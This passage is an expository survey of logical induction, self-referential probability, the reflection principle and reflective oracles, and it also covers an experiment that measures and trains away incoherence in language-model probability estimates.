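Let Dₙ be the sentence that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position grows so quickly with n that no polynomial-time trader can compute the digit by day n. Suppose that whenever a quick rule selects infinitely many of these sentences, one tenth of those selected are true in the long run, even if the rule uses the current prices. Then the price of Dₙ on day n approaches 10 cents.

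To see why, suppose Dₙ cost less than 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on those days, limiting how many unsettled shares it holds at once. "Buy when the price is below 8 cents" is a quick rule for selecting sentences, so about a tenth of the shares will pay $1 each. For every 100 shares, the trader spends at most $8 and receives about $10.

The same theorem applies to g. If g's outputs look random, with 0 appearing half the time, the price of "g(n) = 0" approaches 50 cents. But if a fast program could predict when g outputs 0, traders would use it, and prices would have to reflect its predictions.

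We might also want the reasoner to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the sentences she prices at 80 cents are true. This is harder to guarantee. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible throughout. But the latest block always contains about nine tenths of the sentences so far, so at the end of a block, the proportion that are true is either about 90% or more, or about 10% or less. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents keeps returning to about 80%, and that if it settles down, it settles near 80%.

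### Sentences that PA leaves open

The reasoner becomes confident of each Gₙ in a timely manner, but she never becomes certain of G. If PA does not refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0, and if PA does not prove it, the limit is below 1. The first bound follows from the trader described earlier, which keeps buying shares as a price falls towards 0, and the second from a trader that keeps selling as the price approaches 1.

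The limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is at least C × 2^−k, where C is a fixed positive number and k is the length of the shortest program that writes the sentence, so simpler sentences have a higher minimum price. For any consistent infinite list of axioms that a program can generate, the reasoner's limiting probability that they are all true is positive. It would be zero if the reasoner gave each axiom an independent chance of one half.

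If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of 0=1 with at most f(n) characters" approaches $1 as n increases. But the price of Con, the general statement that PA is consistent, stays strictly between $0 and $1, because the process never excludes worlds with extra, non-standard "numbers". Similarly, if a program never halts, the price of "it runs forever" may never approach $1, but the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0.

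### Prices about prices

The reasoner also prices sentences about her own prices. Suppose that "g(n) = 2" costs 80 cents on day n, while the sentence "the price of 'g(n) = 2' on day n is above 70 cents" costs only 40. A trader's formula can use the first price, so the trader knows the second sentence is true and buys it for a profit of 60 cents. The reasoner therefore learns to be right about her own current prices. The guarantee does not hold when the first price is extremely close to 70 cents, because a trader's formula must be continuous and cannot switch abruptly at that point. The paradoxical sentences about their own prices rely on this gap.

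Her current prices also agree with the prices she expects to have later. A trader can bet on A's price on day m by buying a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "the price of A on day m will be above 0", "above 10 cents" and so on, up to "above 90 cents". Together these shares pay the price of A on day m, rounded up to the next 10 cents, and a bundle with smaller steps reduces the rounding. Her *expected* price for A on day m is what the bundle costs today.

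Suppose A costs 40 cents today and its expected price on day m is 60 cents. Whatever the price q turns out to be that day, a trader can profit as follows.

| Transaction | Cash |
|---|---|
| Buy a share of A today | −$0.40 |
| Sell the bundle today | +$0.60 |
| Sell the share of A on day m | +q |
| Pay the buyer of the bundle | −q |
| Total | +$0.20 |

For any sequence of sentences that is easy to generate, the gap between the reasoner's current prices and the later prices she expects shrinks to zero. A stronger theorem concerns her trust in her later prices. If she supposes that she will later price A above 95 cents, she should now give A a probability of at least about 0.95 on that supposition, even if A currently looks unlikely.

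The theorem makes a sensible exception for paradoxes, so a logical inductor can trust its later judgement in general and still recognise a case where it must fail. Let A be the sentence "the price of A on day m is below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the price will be exactly 50 cents, then A is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near 0. If it supposes that the price will be very close to 50 cents, it gives A a probability of about one half.

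### What the guarantees leave out

In the limit, the price of every theorem is 1, so the reasoner still approaches logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this as the right ideal for unlimited thinking. For finite times, they prove that prices respect patterns in easily written sequences of sentences long before anyone has checked the instances. This postpones omniscience and describes reasoning before the limit much better than relaxed coherence did, but it doesn't rule out gross errors on a given day. They note that on day 17, B might be priced at 1 cent and "A and B" at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first would give A a probability of 1,200% conditional on B, so their definition caps the result at 1.

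No program can compute how long the wait will be. As explained earlier, no coherent assignment for PA has computable error bounds, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor has none even for theorems alone. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence A and any margin, a day after which A's price stays within that margin of $1 if A is a theorem. We could then search for a proof of A while also trying smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price outside the margin after the computed day. One of the searches would always succeed, because a sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below $1. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

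Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they designed their definitions for theoretical clarity, and they leave the trade-off between speed and accuracy as an open problem. The impossibility result concerns a bound for all sentences at once, so particular families of sentences could still have good bounds, but the existing algorithm does not supply them. If the trader who buys cheap Gₙ is the hundredth on the algorithm's list, the limit on its winnings calculated earlier allows more than 10^31 purchases at a profit of 10 cents each.

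The criterion also does not constrain prices on any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, or replace its first billion price lists with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor. A trader can gain only a finite amount from those days, and exploitation requires unlimited winnings. *Logical Induction* answers that an inductor may sometimes jump to unwarranted conclusions but always corrects them eventually. That is true, but every finite record of prices is still the beginning of some logical inductor, so nobody could tell from such a record whether a reasoner met the criterion. Nor is the criterion enough to determine what to bet today.

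The algorithm produces definite prices, but far too slowly to use, because MarketMaker searches for them by brute force. If the day's orders involve only 20 sentences, there are about 10^40 ways to price those sentences in whole cents, and whole cents may not be precise enough. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that its exact running time depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists traders and fractions.

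Gaifman's condition also fails, because every instance of G reaches certainty but G itself does not. As explained earlier, no limit-computable coherent assignment can satisfy the condition. Giving it up lets the reasoner suppose that G is false and ask what would follow, because the limiting price of not-G is then above 0. Her conditional prices again form a logical inductor, now for PA with not-G as an extra axiom.

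Finally, an inductor assigns probabilities to the sentences its traders happen to mention, so someone who needs a good estimate for one sentence by tomorrow cannot direct its computation to that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues concede this and describe their algorithm as purely inductive.

### Bets settled by a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction takes a theory such as PA for granted. They want to explain our trust in PA by the profits traders make when they rely on it. The original framework partly does this, since conditioning an inductor for pure logic on the axioms of PA yields an inductor for PA, but it does not explain why we should choose those axioms.

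Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore want to settle bets without a list of theorems, and they use a game devised by Hintikka. Someone who holds a bet on "some x has F" names finitely many numbers, and at least one of them must have F. If the bet is on "every x has F", the opponent names the numbers, and all of them must have F. The game continues until a calculation can settle what is left. In a bet on the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, the opponent might ask for a pair above 100. The holder can answer with 101 and 103 and collect $1. Checking larger and larger ranges of numbers would not work, because "some number is at least as large as every number" is false but is true of the numbers up to 10, 100 or any other bound.

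The holder of a bet on G wins no matter which numbers the opponent names. The paper's main theorem is that a sentence's price approaches $1 if some program can win the sentence's game against every other program. The price of G would therefore approach $1, even though PA cannot prove G.

The theorem can't be right as stated if a program computes the prices. Every true sentence with at most two layers of "every" and "some" has a winning program, which either has the right number written into it or searches for one. The prices would therefore approach the truth about all such sentences, including sentences about what programs with a halting oracle output. One of those programs could calculate the limiting price of a sentence about its own output and then output whatever makes that price wrong, as in the earlier argument about true Π1 sentences.

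The proof does not seem to cover players who never move. The rules let players pass while they compute, so an opponent in a losing position can pass forever, and the holder never gets paid. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also defeat players who need a long search to find a winning move. The paper acknowledges that its theorem also does not cover sentences for which neither side has a winning program.

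### Small Dutch books for language models

Another way to get a guarantee for a particular day is to count only profits that a trader can lock in immediately. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies this idea to the probabilities language models give when asked whether a claim is true. The traders may combine at most k related sentences. If a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.5, a trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 60 cents and will owe 50 cents whichever is true, a sure profit of 10 cents per share traded.

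With k = 2, traders can compare a claim with its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. With k = 3, they can also test inferences such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". Checking a model against all the listed relations of a fixed size takes polynomial time, while checking full coherence is NP-complete. The measure therefore allows degrees of coherence and can detect a fault immediately. But it covers only relations the tester already knows, so it doesn't help with a theorem whose proof nobody has found.

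Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training causes some of this incoherence. Suppose that half the writers of the training text assert a claim, the other half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. A trader who sells the model a bet on the claim at 70 cents and buys it back at 30 keeps 40 cents. More text or a larger model will not remove this gap. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the writer, but argues that a user's choice of wording is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

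The first experiment measured four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit within a single question format was below 5 cents per share, and it was at most 2.4 cents for every model. Larger faults appeared only in a later analysis that compared answers to a Russian and an English format. The average profit was 15 cents for the smallest model and 6 cents for the largest. The largest model's median profit was 0 on capital cities, but 43 cents on mountain heights and 48 cents on river lengths.

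The next experiments trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the best trader's profit. Some early runs became coherent in useless ways, such as giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which rewards accurate probabilities on claims with known answers.

| Training | Median profit from negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
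| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With calibration and the trader penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The penalty accounts for all of the improvement across formats, while calibration alone accounts for part of the improvement on negations. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with both additions and 83% with neither. Coherence also improved on three-sentence comparisons absent from the training. Two of the ten runs still failed the stability test. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a model with 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed.

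A model can score low even if its probabilities are unreasonable. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit close to zero within each format, but it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1. If a model gives a false claim probability 1 and its negation probability 0, these traders cannot make a sure profit from the pair.

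## Coherent probabilities that refer to themselves

Sentences about its own probabilities are a harder problem for a coherent assignment than for a logical inductor. A logical inductor can be incoherent every day, and its prices for sentences about its own prices only have to become sensible eventually.

Such sentences can describe ordinary situations. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice can't pretend. She will therefore be promoted if and only if her probability of promotion is below one half. Suppose a bookmaker knows this and trades bets that pay $1 if she is promoted. If her probability is 0.6, he sells her a bet for 59 cents, and it pays nothing. If it is 0.4, he buys a bet from her for 41 cents, and she owes him $1. Every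 probability she could have leads to a sure loss. Michael Caie has argued that cases like this can make incoherence rational. Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can even require negative probabilities, and concludes that Alice should not bet according to her probabilities here.

Some formal languages avoid self-reference by treating "it is at least 90% probable that" as a phrase that attaches to one sentence at a time, like "not". But these languages can't express generalisations such as "every tautology has probability 1". To express these, a language has to treat probability as a property of sentences' code numbers, and Gödel's technique then makes self-referential sentences unavoidable.

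### Exact self-knowledge

Let us add a symbol P to the language of PA or a stronger theory, so that its sentences can mention the reasoner's probabilities. Ideally, she would know these probabilities exactly. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Now let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 1".

- Suppose P(L) is less than 1. Then she is certain that it is less than 1. But this is just what L states, so P(L) is 1.
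- Suppose P(L) is 1. Then she is certain that P(L) is less than 1. Since her certainties about her own probabilities are correct, P(L) is less than 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, and the reasoner only has to notice that L and "P(L) is less than 1" are equivalent and give them the same probability. A reasoner who knows hardly any theorems would face the same contradiction, so giving up logical omniscience does not solve the problem.

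### An infinitesimal error

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a repair in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They keep only one direction of the equivalence:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

This is the *probabilistic reflection principle*. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, it also implies a slightly weaker converse. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(A) ≤ b", then P(A) is in that range, because otherwise she would be certain that it was outside.

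Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3", where P gives the probabilities of a reasoner who satisfies the reflection principle. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, so G would have probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of G, so G would have probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must equal the threshold, 0.3. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences also approach the threshold. The reflection principle makes the reasoner certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it doesn't determine on which side of 0.3 the reasoner believes P(G) falls. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes the reasoner as giving about a 30% chance to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to it being slightly above.

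Neither of the truth values 0 and 1 works for G, but an intermediate probability does. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth.

For L, the first of the two cases above is still contradictory, so P(L) must be 1.

| Sentence | Her probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| P(L) is above 0.9 | 1 | true |
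| P(L) is above 0.999999 | 1 | true |
| P(L) is less than 1 | 1 | false |
| P(L) is exactly 1 | 0 | true |

She is certain that P(L) is below 1, but by less than any positive fraction. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent, though no ordinary number satisfies them all. The models in which they are all true contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one team member calls this a modest limitation and compares it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between decimals.

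The error is infinitesimal for a single probability, but it can reverse her opinion of a generalisation. Suppose the base theory is ordinary set theory. For each positive integer n, she is certain that P(L) is above 1 − 1/n. Yet she gives probability 0 to "for every n, P(L) is above 1 − 1/n", because that would mean P(L) is not less than 1. Gaifman's condition requires this generalisation to have probability 1.

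### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. This theorem extends Brouwer's, which guarantees that MarketMaker's prices exist, to rules that assign each point a set of points.

1. Treat every coherent assignment for the extended language as a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate per sentence.
2. For each assignment Q, list every report "a < P(A) < b" that is correct if P stands for Q.
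3. Match Q with the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every report on its list.
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set. It is certain of every correct report about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

The theorem applies only if each set is nonempty and convex. Each set is nonempty because we can interpret the symbol P as Q and give probability 1 to whatever is then true. Each is convex because if two assignments give probability 1 to everything on the same list, so does any weighted average of them.

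The last condition is that if Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on approach Q, each Rₙ is in Qₙ's set, and the Rₙ approach R, then R is in Q's set. If Q(A) is strictly between 0.2 and 0.4, then Qₙ(A) eventually is too. From that point Rₙ assigns probability 1 to the report that P(A) is in that interval, and so R does as well. This would fail if the intervals included their endpoints, because Qₙ(A) could approach 0.4 from above, and "P(A) is at most 0.4" would then be correct for Q but not for any Qₙ.

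### Still certain of every theorem

The assignment is coherent, so it still assigns probability 1 to the correct value of the 87,653rd digit of pi. No program can compute it, for the same reason that no program can compute any coherent assignment for PA. Christiano and colleagues solved a problem of self-reference but not the problem of logical omniscience.

Their proof does not show how to find the assignment, but a program can approach one. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, replaces the undefined symbol P with a formula describing a particular program with a halting oracle. But the base theory might then prove something about the program that conflicts with the reports its probabilities are supposed to satisfy.

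The program prevents this by first searching for a proof that it will not assign certain values to certain sentences. If it finds one, it assigns those values. A consistent theory can't contain such a proof, because it could also prove that the program does assign those values. Once the oracle confirms that no such proof exists, the program builds a complete theory in which P is coherent and reflective, much as in Lindenbaum's construction, and reads its probabilities from that theory. However, the base theory can prove very little about these probabilities, which makes them less useful to an agent reasoning about itself.

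### Trusting oneself in general

The reflection principle is true of the reasoner, but she can't accept it as a general statement about herself. She is certain that P(L) is less than 1. If she also accepted the principle for all sentences, she would conclude that "P(L) is less than 1" has probability 1. If she accepted that her probabilities were coherent as well, she would conclude that L has probability 1, which contradicts P(L) being less than 1. She must therefore give probability 0 to the principle and her coherence both holding.

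*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents this kind of impossibility result. Its author had hoped that a reasoner could start with a small probability that she was reflective and raise it by conditioning, but conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0. A coherent assignment can assign probability 1 to its own coherence and to a general reflection principle, but only if it does not satisfy the original principle.

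The original aim was to let AI systems trust successors that reason as they do, despite the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses. The procrastination paradox, a thought experiment, shows what can go wrong. There is one agent per day, forever, and all the agents use the same reflective assignment. They all want someone to press a button eventually, but each presses it only if the probability that a later agent will do so is below 1.

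Let B₅ be the sentence "someone presses the button on day 5 or later", and suppose P(B₅) is below 1. B₆ entails B₅, so P(B₆) is below 1 too. By the reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(B₆) is below 1, so they are certain that the agent on day 5 presses the button. But then P(B₅) is 1, a contradiction. The same argument works for every other day. Every agent is therefore certain that a later one will press the button, so no agent presses it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* likewise reports that Christiano's logic fails this test.

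A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a problem for individual decisions as well. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.1", which has probability 0.1. An agent can take $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless H is true, so the gamble should be worth about $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the reflection principle does not restrict the probability of H given that it gambles. If that conditional probability is above 0.5, the gamble looks worse than $5, and the agent takes the $5 as it predicted.

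### Leaving some probabilities open

Campbell-Moore finds the approximate principle interesting but prefers to build on theories of truth. In 1975 Saul Kripke proposed evaluating sentences in stages, starting with "snow is white", then "'snow is white' is true", and so on. A sentence that denies its own truth never gets a value, because we would need to know its value already in order to evaluate it.

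Her version starts with possible worlds and, for each world, a set of weights over the worlds. If half the weight is on worlds where a coin lands heads, "heads" gets probability 0.5. At the next stage, "the probability of heads is 0.5" can get a probability, and so on. The sentence about Alice's promotion may never get an exact probability, and its value can remain a range from 0 to 1.

This approach gives up part of coherence. If λ is the sentence "λ is not true", then "λ or not-λ" does not get probability 1, although it is a tautology. The principle of self-knowledge also has to be restated. Her earlier paper, *How to express self-referential probability*, argues that the principle should apply only where a statement about a probability is true in Kripke's sense. It then no longer constrains paradoxical sentences, which removes the contradiction.

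Losing tautologies in this way doesn't help describe a person who can't work out a digit of pi. Campbell-Moore keeps the standard natural numbers fixed, so arithmetical truths remain certain, including those that PA cannot prove. Her complete list of axioms also needs a rule that draws a conclusion from infinitely many premises, one for each number, and no program could apply it.

She also develops a version that keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but revises the probabilities repeatedly. In one variant, a sentence's new probability is the share of earlier stages of revision at which it was true. Alice's sentence is true whenever that share is below one half and false otherwise, so the share approaches one half. However, the revisions continue through infinitely many stages and beyond, and it is hard to justify choosing any one stage as correct.

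### Axioms without self-knowledge

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, keep classical logic and ask which principles about probability are safe to assume. "Typefree" means that probabilities apply to all sentences, including those that mention probability. Their basic system, RKf, has the usual finite addition rules and a proof rule that allows one to conclude P(A) = 1 after proving A. It does not assume that whatever has probability 1 is true.

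Even this system cannot include the axiom that if P(A) = 1, then P("P(A) = 1") = 1. Suppose P(L) were 1. By the axiom, "P(L) = 1" would also have probability 1. But "P(L) = 1" is the negation of L, so P(L) would be 0. Therefore P(L) is less than 1, which proves L. The proof rule then gives P(L) = 1, a contradiction.

A principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial also fails. It requires the probability of A, given that P(A) = a, to be a whenever "P(A) = a" has positive probability. For L and a = 1, this would require L to be certain given that L is false. That is impossible, so "P(L) = 1" must have probability 0, which means that L has probability 1. But the proof rule then gives "P(L) = 1" probability 1, which is a contradiction.

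For each theorem, RKf can prove that the theorem has probability 1. But no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general statement "everything this system proves has probability 1". Such an extension proves that 0=1 has probability 0, so from the general statement it could prove that 0=1 is not one of its theorems. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

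Cieśliński and colleagues recommend RKf as a minimal background theory because all its theorems can be true of the ordinary numbers. That is an advantage over Christiano's assignment, but RKf requires a reasoner to have much less self-knowledge. It even allows every probability to be 0 or 1. A reasoner could then give G probability 1 while being certain that P(G) is less than 0.3.

Their stronger system, RKσ, adds Gaifman's condition. It is consistent, but an argument that the philosopher Vann McGee first used about truth shows that it cannot be correct about the ordinary numbers. Consider this endless list:

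1. P(M) = 1.
2. Sentence 1 has probability 1.
3. Sentence 2 has probability 1, and so on.

Let M be the sentence "something on this list is false". Suppose M is false, so everything on the list is true. Then P(M) is 1 by the first sentence. The later sentences give every sentence on the list probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition "everything on the list is true" also has probability 1. This is the negation of M, so P(M) would also be 0, which is a contradiction. RKσ therefore proves M. Its proof rule then lets it prove each sentence on the list in turn, although it has also proved that at least one of them is false. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as an outright contradiction.

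## Reflective oracles: predicting agents that predict you

Two reasoners who try to predict each other can run into the same kind of circularity as one reasoner who assigns a probability to a sentence about her own probabilities. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code.

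The two programs cannot both predict correctly. If the first is going to play heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that too, so it plays tails instead of heads. The same reasoning rules out the first playing tails.

If each program runs the other's code to predict it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither ever moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to deduce which cup holds the poison from what his opponent expects him to think. Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help, because it lets them predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the oracle, as both players now can.

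Game theorists usually solve the problem by letting players randomise. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. In Matching Pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But classical game theory starts from a list of players and treats them differently from everything else in the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that predict their opponents the same way they predict rocks or clouds.

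### An oracle that may toss a coin

Their *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. The programs can also toss coins. Each question names a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Provided that M is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

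- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If it is below p, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose at random.

Now take a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let p be the probability that the program outputs 1. If p were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and the program would never output 1. If p were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p is 0.5, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

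If the program queries the oracle with the threshold 0.3 instead, the same argument gives 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle answers yes 70% of the time and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Under the reflection principle, the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3" also had a probability equal to its own threshold.

An agent can find any such probability as precisely as it likes by asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to a range of width 1/1,024.

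### Choosing an action with one question

Suppose an agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which evaluates each action by what would happen if the agent's output were replaced with that action and the rest of the world stayed the same. The agent can't safely estimate the results by simulating the world many times, because the world might contain other agents that are simulating the agent.

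Instead, the agent writes a comparison program. This program simulates the world once with each action, measures the two outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

If $20 counts as 1 and $15 as 0.75, the program outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. If the outcomes depend on chance, the program's overall probability of outputting 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. With three or more actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

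The agent never runs the comparison program, so the regress doesn't start. It just asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer, so another agent's comparison program can include this agent without looping forever.

As Wyeth and colleagues point out, an agent that calculates both expected utilities more and more precisely until one is clearly higher will never finish if the two are equal, and in Matching Pennies they have to be equal.

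### Matching Pennies with numbers

Let *a* be the first player's chance of playing heads and *b* the second player's, and let a win count as 1 and a loss as 0. The first player wins with probability *b* if she plays heads and 1 − *b* if she plays tails. With heads as action 1, her comparison program outputs 1 with probability

(*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1) / 2 = *b*.

She therefore plays heads if *b* is above one half and tails if it is below. The second player wants the choices to differ, so his comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

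| Suppose *a* is | His program outputs 1 with probability | So *b* must be | So *a* must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any value | 0.5 only if *b* is 0.5 |

The assumptions in the first two rows lead to contradictions. In the third row, any value of *b* other than 0.5 would make the first player certain of her choice, so *a* would not be 0.5. Both players therefore choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

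When the oracle has a free choice, it may have to answer with unequal odds. Suppose a match on tails pays the first player only 50 cents. She is indifferent between heads and tails when *b* = 0.5 × (1 − *b*), which gives *b* = 1/3. The second player's payoffs are unchanged, so his comparison program still outputs 1 exactly half the time. But the oracle must now answer yes to his question one time in three, because any other rate would stop the first player from randomising.

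Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that if the oracle follows its rules, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play. For example, two drivers who want to be on the same side of the road can both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal chances. Each of these equilibria occurs under some reflective oracle, and neither driver's reasoning favours one over the others.

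### Why such an oracle exists

The program that does the opposite of the oracle's prediction illustrates the existence proof. Let x again be the chance of a yes and y the chance that the program outputs 1. The program sets y to 1 − x. The oracle's rules set x to 1 if y is above 0.5 and to 0 if y is below 0.5, and allow any x from 0 to 1 if y is exactly 0.5. Only x = y = 0.5 satisfies both conditions. If the rules required the oracle to answer always yes or always no when y is 0.5, there would be no solution.

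The full proof has one number like x for each question and one like y for each program.

1. Start with any values for all these numbers.
2. Work out which chances of a yes the oracle's rules allow, given the programs' current output probabilities.
3. Update each program's output probability by following one step of its run. If the step is a coin toss, average the probabilities of the two states it could lead to. If it is a question to the oracle, average them according to the current chance of a yes.
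4. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some set of values is among the updates that these rules allow for it. Its chances of a yes define a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem applies because step 2 allows the whole range from 0 to 1 wherever the answer would otherwise jump from no to yes.

For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof that derives oracles from games. The programs in the set may ask only questions from the set, and only a limited number of times. Each question gets a player who can choose 1 or 0. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is p, so the player chooses 1 whenever the correct answer is yes. A program may ask the same question several times and need independent answers, so the game also includes copies of each player. A variant of Matching Pennies forces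 each copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the original. Three questions with at most four calls each require a game with 27 players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria then gives the oracle's answers.

### Correct answers without any work

An agent with a reflective oracle can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 by writing a program that computes the digit and outputs 1 if so. It then asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above one half. It gets the correct answer in a single step, and the googolth digit takes no longer. The agent therefore knows the result of every computation that halts, as coherence requires.

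Fallenstein and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They defend the ideal reasoner as a manageable first approximation, and suggest that it could help to separate the effects of limited reasoning from the effects of being part of the world one reasons about. This is a reasonable defence of using the oracle to study self-reference, but it does not solve the problem of logical omniscience.

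Unlike a program that computes a digit, a program that searches for a proof may never halt. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in PA and outputs 1 if it finds a proof of A, or 0 if it finds a proof of not-A. If PA proves or refutes A, the program halts and the oracle's answer is correct. Otherwise, the search never ends and the three rules do not apply.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a stronger kind of oracle, which an appendix to the 2015 paper proves exists. This oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The answer must be yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.8. For p from 0.5 to 0.8, Leike and colleagues allow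 any answers. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cut-off, such as 0.6, with yes below it and no above it. The oracle then answers as if the program always halted and output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4.

With the stronger oracle, a program can compute a coherent assignment for PA, which no ordinary program can do. Using a version of Lindenbaum's construction, the program takes each sentence A in turn and considers a search that outputs 1 if it finds a proof of A from PA and the program's earlier choices, and 0 if it finds a refutation. It asks the oracle whether the search outputs 1 with probability above one half, and chooses A if the answer is yes and not-A if the answer is no. If PA and the earlier choices prove or refute A, the answer is correct, and if they do neither, both choices are consistent with them. If PA is consistent, the chance that the program chooses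 A is therefore a coherent probability, and the agent can ask the oracle for its value. Reflective oracles therefore make logical omniscience available to any agent that has the oracle, but they don't show how to reason without it.

The agent still can't rely on the oracle to tell it which programs halt. Suppose a program runs another program, e, and outputs 1 if e halts. When p is one half, the oracle must answer yes if e halts, but may give either answer if e never halts. A no would therefore prove that e runs forever, but a yes wouldn't show whether e halts. Leike and colleagues show that no other method of deciding which programs halt works with every reflective oracle.

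Some reflective oracles do contain information about which programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues note that a reflective oracle can give any answers about a program that never halts. For example, when asked about such a program on input n, it could answer yes exactly when the nth program halts. But an agent that did not already know this about its oracle would have no reason to trust those answers.

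### Approaching an oracle by trial and error

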